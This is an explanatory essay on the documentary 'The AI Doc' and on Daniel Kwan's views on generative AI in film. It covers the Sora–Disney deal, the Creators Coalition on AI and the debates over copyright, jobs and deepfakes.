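*The AI Doc* premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026, in the theatre where *The Social Dilemma* had opened six years earlier, and reached US cinemas on 27 March. It took $646,020 in 786 cinemas on its first weekend, about $822 per cinema, and 61% less on its second. The Numbers lists a US total of $1,271,825 after two weeks. At $12 a ticket, that would be a little over 100,000 people, about a thousandth of the audience for *The Day After*. The total excludes the British release in June and home viewing after the video release on 14 April, so the real audience was larger, but the cinema figures fall far short of the national event that Harris and Raskin wanted.

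*The AI Doc* had won no major award by early December. The Critics Choice Documentary Awards nominated it for best science or nature documentary and for best narration, by Roher and Lindy, according to the Critics Choice Association's *Nominations Unveiled For The 11th Annual Critics Choice Documentary Awards*. Both prizes went to other films on 8 November. In late November the Academy had only just published its list of 190 documentaries eligible for the next Oscars, according to Cinema Tropical's *For Your Consideration*.

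Evidence that the film changed anyone's mind is anecdotal, and no evidence links the film to the push for AI legislation later in the year. Raskin, who was already convinced, said that seeing it with an audience renewed his commitment. Tremper's 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, could explain how AI works after watching it. Kwan described a screening for high-school students in Salt Lake City, where one heavy ChatGPT user said the film had made him question how he was using the chatbot.

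## Generative AI in filmmaking and the Creators Coalition on AI

*The AI Doc* barely covers how AI might affect filmmaking, but Kwan discussed it at length in January 2026, with Gordon-Levitt and then at the Sundance Film Festival. He expects technology companies to do to film what Uber did to taxis. He helped start the Creators Coalition on AI (CCAI) so that the people who make films could set their own terms first.

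### The Uber forecast

In the HITRECORD conversation, Kwan recalled being pleased with Uber when it was new, cheap and convenient. He said passengers now pay more, while drivers earn less and lack the labour protections taxi drivers had. Gordon-Levitt had recently paid about $90 for a ride from the airport, and the driver told him he was getting $30 of it. Kwan thinks Spotify did something similar to musicians.

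Streaming is the case Kwan knows best, where the studios did much of the damage themselves. They tried to copy the technology companies' model and created a bubble, which Kwan thinks devalued films and changed how audiences felt about going to the cinema. He says that since the bubble burst, the US has had fewer productions and films have become harder to make.

Kwan thinks AI video can do the same kind of harm without competing with *Oppenheimer*, as long as it is free, easy to get and good enough for the general public. He compares it to McDonald's, which he loves, and which changed how a whole country eats without serving especially good food. Gordon-Levitt leaves open whether AI will ever make great art, but he expects it to beat any human at making content that draws views. YouTube or Netflix would then have little business reason to pay people for that content.

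The weakest step in the Uber comparison is the middle one, in which one company captures the market. A ride-hailing app becomes more useful as more drivers join it, so the biggest tends to stay the biggest. Video generators benefit less from this effect, and a filmmaker can use one company's tool for one shot and a rival's for the next. Gordon-Levitt's reservation was that the old taxi trade was exclusive and had its own corruption, and he isn't sure the world was better before Uber.

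OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, as an app in September 2025, and it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). People could use it to make videos of famous characters and actors, and an outcry in Hollywood forced OpenAI to back down within days, according to The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. On 11 December, Disney announced a three-year agreement to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

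By January, downloads had fallen 45%. On 24 March OpenAI announced it was dropping Sora, and the Disney deal ended with it. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and 24 September for the developer interface. Teams from the two companies had been working together on a Sora project the evening before the announcement, and Disney's team learned of the decision half an hour after that meeting, according to Reuters' *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney, sources say* (2026). OpenAI wanted to concentrate on more lucrative coding and business products. In Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown*, the lawyer Michael Traube thinks the two companies had probably never agreed final terms on the investment.

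OpenAI's entry into the market drew a lot of attention, but the company never captured it. Passable, easily available AI video did not hold people's interest for even six months. That is some evidence against Kwan's forecast, but it is limited because Sora's app showed only AI clips, and he is more worried about AI video mixed in with everything else people watch. Other companies' generators also stayed on the market. The way the deal ended lends some support to his complaint about who has the power. Disney, one of the world's largest entertainment companies, had made plans around a product that its partner could abruptly cancel.

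### Why a copyright settlement would not be enough

Hollywood's best-known grievance about AI is that companies have trained their models on films, books and music without asking the people who made them. Kwan expects some settlement, with or without his coalition, because the executives and investors on both sides have money at stake. He fears that everyone will then declare the problem of ethical AI solved, and that the pressure artists have built up will disappear.

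A settlement would pay copyright holders. Studios own the copyright in most of Kwan's films, and the cinematographer, costume designer and gaffer (head of lighting) own none of it. The Disney deal would have been an extreme case, with no licensing fee to share with the animators even if Disney had wanted to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that Disney was to be paid entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, instead of cash.

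Later contributions to the debate support his worry that people will stop discussing jobs. Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks, published an essay in September 2026 urging artists to negotiate for consent, credit and pay. Lang (2026) notes in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation* that Katzenberg left questions about displaced jobs mostly unanswered. In November the producer Cary Woods listed artists' legitimate concerns as ownership, compensation, consent and misuse of their work. Woods (2026) argues in *Hollywood's AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter* that AI could help filmmakers make films that would otherwise never reach the screen, and that sound, digital cameras and computer graphics never removed the need for creative vision. That is true, but a film that needs just as much creative vision can still need far fewer people to make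 it.

Gordon-Levitt wants AI companies to need people's consent to use their work, pay them for it, let them restrict how it is used, and be open about what they take. He notes that film workers signed away their copyrights before anyone imagined that films would be used to train AI to do their jobs. He suggests that YouTube, which already pays creators about half of the advertising money, could trace which videos contributed to an AI-made clip and pay the uploaders. He admits that this system would be hard to build. It also wouldn't help a gaffer, who has no videos to upload and whose best work belongs to a studio.

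### What Kwan wants instead

Kwan wants the industry to deal with jobs, deepfakes and the place of human creativity at the same time as copyright. He concedes that this is too much for one group, but thinks whatever the group leaves for later will be forgotten.

Kwan wants to protect people's livelihoods and the training that passes film crafts from one generation to the next. For people whose jobs can't be saved, he proposes an automation tax to pay for retraining and other help with the transition. He says AI companies talk gleefully about replacing workers, so they should be responsible for looking after them. Gordon-Levitt replied that for-profit companies would never do this voluntarily, and Kwan agreed that they would have to be forced.

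He has given few details of the tax, and it would be awkward to apply to film because most crew members are freelance. A studio that uses AI to finish a three-week effects job in two days may not lay anyone off, because it never offers freelancers the work. A tax on layoffs would miss this, and a tax on AI use would also hit small filmmakers who could never have afforded a crew. Semafor reported in June 2026 that generative AI was already reducing the number of steps needed to make effects-heavy films. An artist can build a rough scene and have a model make its physics look real, which otherwise takes a lot of labour and computing power. The claim came from an executive at Amazon Web Services, who had a reason to make it sound easy because the company sells computing to studios.

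At Sundance, Kwan said the savings from AI could give film workers nine-to-five jobs if they push back together, according to Book and Film Globe's *At Sundance, Filmmaking and the Festival Contemplate Apocalypse and Rebirth Collide*. His crews work 14 to 16 hours a day and have to travel abroad because productions follow tax credits. By default, he expects all the gains to go to the top. A producer who can finish a film with less labour can shorten everyone's day or hire half as many people, but only hiring fewer people saves the producer money. Crews would have to bargain for shorter days in an industry that Kwan says was shrinking before AI arrived.

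Kwan thinks Hollywood should lead the fight for rules on deepfakes because it still has influence and he doubts anyone else will step in. He can't see how society or business can function if nobody knows what is real. He is also wary of handing over training data. During the festival, he told people to stop posting old photographs for a social media trend about 2016, because companies were using them to teach machines how people age (mxdwn, 2026).

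Finally, Kwan asks for restraint. He thinks roughly 99% of the ways people would use generative AI are bad for society, and he wants public programmes to exercise the imagination, like those that promote physical fitness. He also wants guidelines that work like nutrition labels on food. In his view, using AI to clean up a recording takes nobody's job, but using it to generate a homemade *Avatar* sequel with a fraction of the craftspeople is much more of a problem.

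### The Creators Coalition on AI

Kwan began talking to Gordon-Levitt about a coalition in mid-2025. They announced it on 16 December, earlier than planned, and Gordon-Levitt later said that something had "merited a response". He didn't say what it was, but Disney had announced its OpenAI deal five days before, and Hollywood's unions were unimpressed, according to Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026).

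The group had 18 founders, among them Kwan, Wang and Gordon-Levitt, and more than 500 signatories soon after the launch, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026). By mid-January Gordon-Levitt was speaking of many thousands. Natalie Portman, Guillermo del Toro and Paul McCartney are on the list, as The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* reported. Its four pillars are:

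- consent and fair pay for work used as training data
- protection for jobs
- safeguards against deepfakes and other misuse
- keeping human creativity at the centre of the work

The CCAI is an advisory body and doesn't negotiate contracts. In HitRecord's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI*, Gordon-Levitt said the threat came from the big AI companies' business practices, not the technology. He wanted YouTubers, podcasters and newsletter writers to join as well as people in film.

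Kwan describes the plan in four steps. First the coalition unites everyone who makes things, from unions and studios to people posting videos online. Next it builds agreed rules and systems for using AI responsibly. Then it fights those who use AI irresponsibly, through lawsuits, public pressure and legislation, especially in California, which is home to both the film and AI industries. It also connects with teachers, doctors and others facing the same problem.

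One of the coalition's first acts was to bring the leaders of the directors', writers', performers' and crew unions into one room with the Teamsters and Producers United. Kwan thinks union bargaining solves important problems but reaches only the studios. For example, the contract that ended the 2023 actors' strike required studios to get performers' consent before creating digital replicas of them, but it placed no obligations on OpenAI or Google.

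That is a good reason for a wider group, but it makes the coalition's unity look easier than it is. Studios and crews have a common opponent when an AI company takes their films without paying. Kwan says the important dividing line isn't between labour and the studios, but on jobs, the coalition's second pillar, it very often is, because a studio that needs fewer people saves money.

### Four objections

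Some artists ask why the coalition doesn't call for a ban on generative AI. Kwan says he shares all their worries and has little wish to use the technology himself. But he argues that it already exists and is good enough to do damage even if it never improves. He thinks a ban would drive its use underground, and that decision-makers ridicule and dismiss anyone who asks for one. He would rather use his influence, while it lasts, to get voice actors and animators into the meetings where decisions are made.

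Kwan goes too far when he says that full bans never work on any technology. The Montreal Protocol got rid of nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and Kwan signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. His more careful point, that people need a safe option to turn to, holds up better. The ozone treaty worked partly because manufacturers had substitutes. Superintelligence also differs from video generators, which millions of people already use, because nobody has released it yet.

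Others suspect the coalition is a group of stars protecting themselves. Kwan answers that about 90% of the union members are ordinary working people and that the founders include visual-effects artists and voice actors, though he admits this doesn't guarantee a good result. Gordon-Levitt says he is rooting for two young people with no money who use AI to make the next blockbuster, but that AI companies will take advantage of them too unless there are rules. Kwan adds that "democratizing" a tool without sharing the power and money leaves very few people able to earn a living from it. The suspicion has some basis, since actors own their likenesses and would gain from a consent-and-pay deal that gave a gaffer nothing. Kwan's insistence on jobs is a better answer than the membership figures.

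A third complaint concerns coalition founders who have their own AI companies. The actor Natasha Lyonne co-founded Asteria, a studio that uses AI models trained only on licensed material. Kwan says that she and a colleague started the company because they were worried about how the big laboratories worked, and that the coalition needs people who understand the technology. He grants that licensing has made Asteria's models slower and perhaps not as good. This is a fair defence of including her, but she still has a conflict of interest, because a standard that approved only licensed training data would disadvantage Asteria's larger rivals. The coalition could address this by excluding founders with AI businesses from the final decision on any such standard.

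The four pillars don't cover the environment, even though Wang first became worried about AI because of its energy use. Kwan says a volunteer group with little time and money should keep to what it knows and leave the subject to organisations already working on it, at least for now. He supports communities that block data centres. He also thinks some uses of generative AI would be better for the planet than Hollywood's habit of building huge sets and then destroying them. He thinks small models made for one task could do much of the work with far less energy. He gave no figures for either claim.

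### Andrew Ng's view

The computer scientist and Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng joined Kwan, Wang and the producer Janet Yang on a Sundance panel that the actor Daniel Dae Kim organised. In *Why Hollywood Worries About AI*, Ng says he felt like the odd one out. He found the filmmakers anxious about unlicensed training and lost jobs, and resentful that AI felt forced on them, whereas celebrities had felt free to use or ignore social media. He blames this partly on AI leaders who describe their own product as unstoppable and dangerous.

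Ng hopes that AI tools will make it easier for millions of people to create video. He worries that Hollywood's mood will lead to more films like *The Terminator*, which would put people off useful AI. He admits that most people in technology want a more open internet and freer use of creative work, but he thinks both industries want guardrails against deepfakes and a smooth transition for people who lose their jobs.

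Ng sees the clearest conflict over copyright and counts jobs and deepfakes as common ground. Kwan expects nearly the reverse, that copyright will get settled and the other two issues will be dropped. He and Ng may agree only on the easy part of those issues, though. Ng suggests that displaced workers could learn new skills, while Kwan wants AI companies to pay for the retraining, and a tax to fund it would quickly test their agreement.

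### The record by December 2026

In January the CCAI was run by volunteers and was looking for an executive director and funding. Tremper gave a public update in June. By early December it does not appear to have announced a director, a major funder, standards or a lawsuit. A group that mostly brings people together may achieve things it never announces, and downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam* describes more than six months of talks with unions, studios and agencies before the launch. But Kwan's plan depends on setting standards, because without them the coalition has little basis for fighting anyone. He told Gordon-Levitt that nobody could yet tell who was behaving well and who badly.

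eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reports that by July studios were forming partnerships with AI start-ups and using the technology more and more openly, while insisting that the creative process would remain untouched.

A different group produced the most developed attempt at a shared vocabulary. The producer Kathleen Kennedy, who ran Lucasfilm until January 2026, and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, had been holding private meetings of filmmakers, studio executives and technologists since November 2023, two years before the CCAI's launch. In August 2026, a larger gathering of 120 people produced the group's first public document, *Human Generative Workflows*. Rushfield (2026) introduced it in *Hollywood's Secret AI Talks Go Public*, published in The Ankler, a Hollywood trade publication. Rushfield attended on condition that he would not reveal the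 full list of participants, so it is unclear whether Kwan took part in the talks.

The document sorts AI use by how much control the artist has, as Magpie, a small website, explains:

| Category | What it covers | Copyright, in the group's view |
|---|---|---|
| Utility techniques and embedded AI | Technical jobs such as removing noise or cutting an object out of footage | Protected |
| Human generative workflows | Artists direct the models, train them on their own work and revise the results in detail | Protected |
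| Machine-generative | Prompts produce voices, performances or stories that replace human work | Probably not protected |

The Runway tool used on the rocks in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* would belong in the first category. The group's example of the second is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short by Connie He, whose team trained Google's image models on its own artwork and made the decisions behind every frame. A Google vice-president took part in the talks, so the framework has a conflict of interest similar to the one involving Asteria.

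These categories are close to the labels Kwan asked for at Sundance, and they give studios a self-interested reason to keep artists in charge. If a studio leaves the creative choices to a machine, anyone may be able to copy the film. According to Magpie, filmmakers will not decide the matter, and studios might not either. American courts may eventually provide some clarity, but not for a long time.

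But the framework measures control, and an artist can have complete control over a film that employs five people instead of fifty. The framework could help with contracts and credits for those who remain. The other forty-five would still need the job protection and retraining money that Kwan has been asking for.
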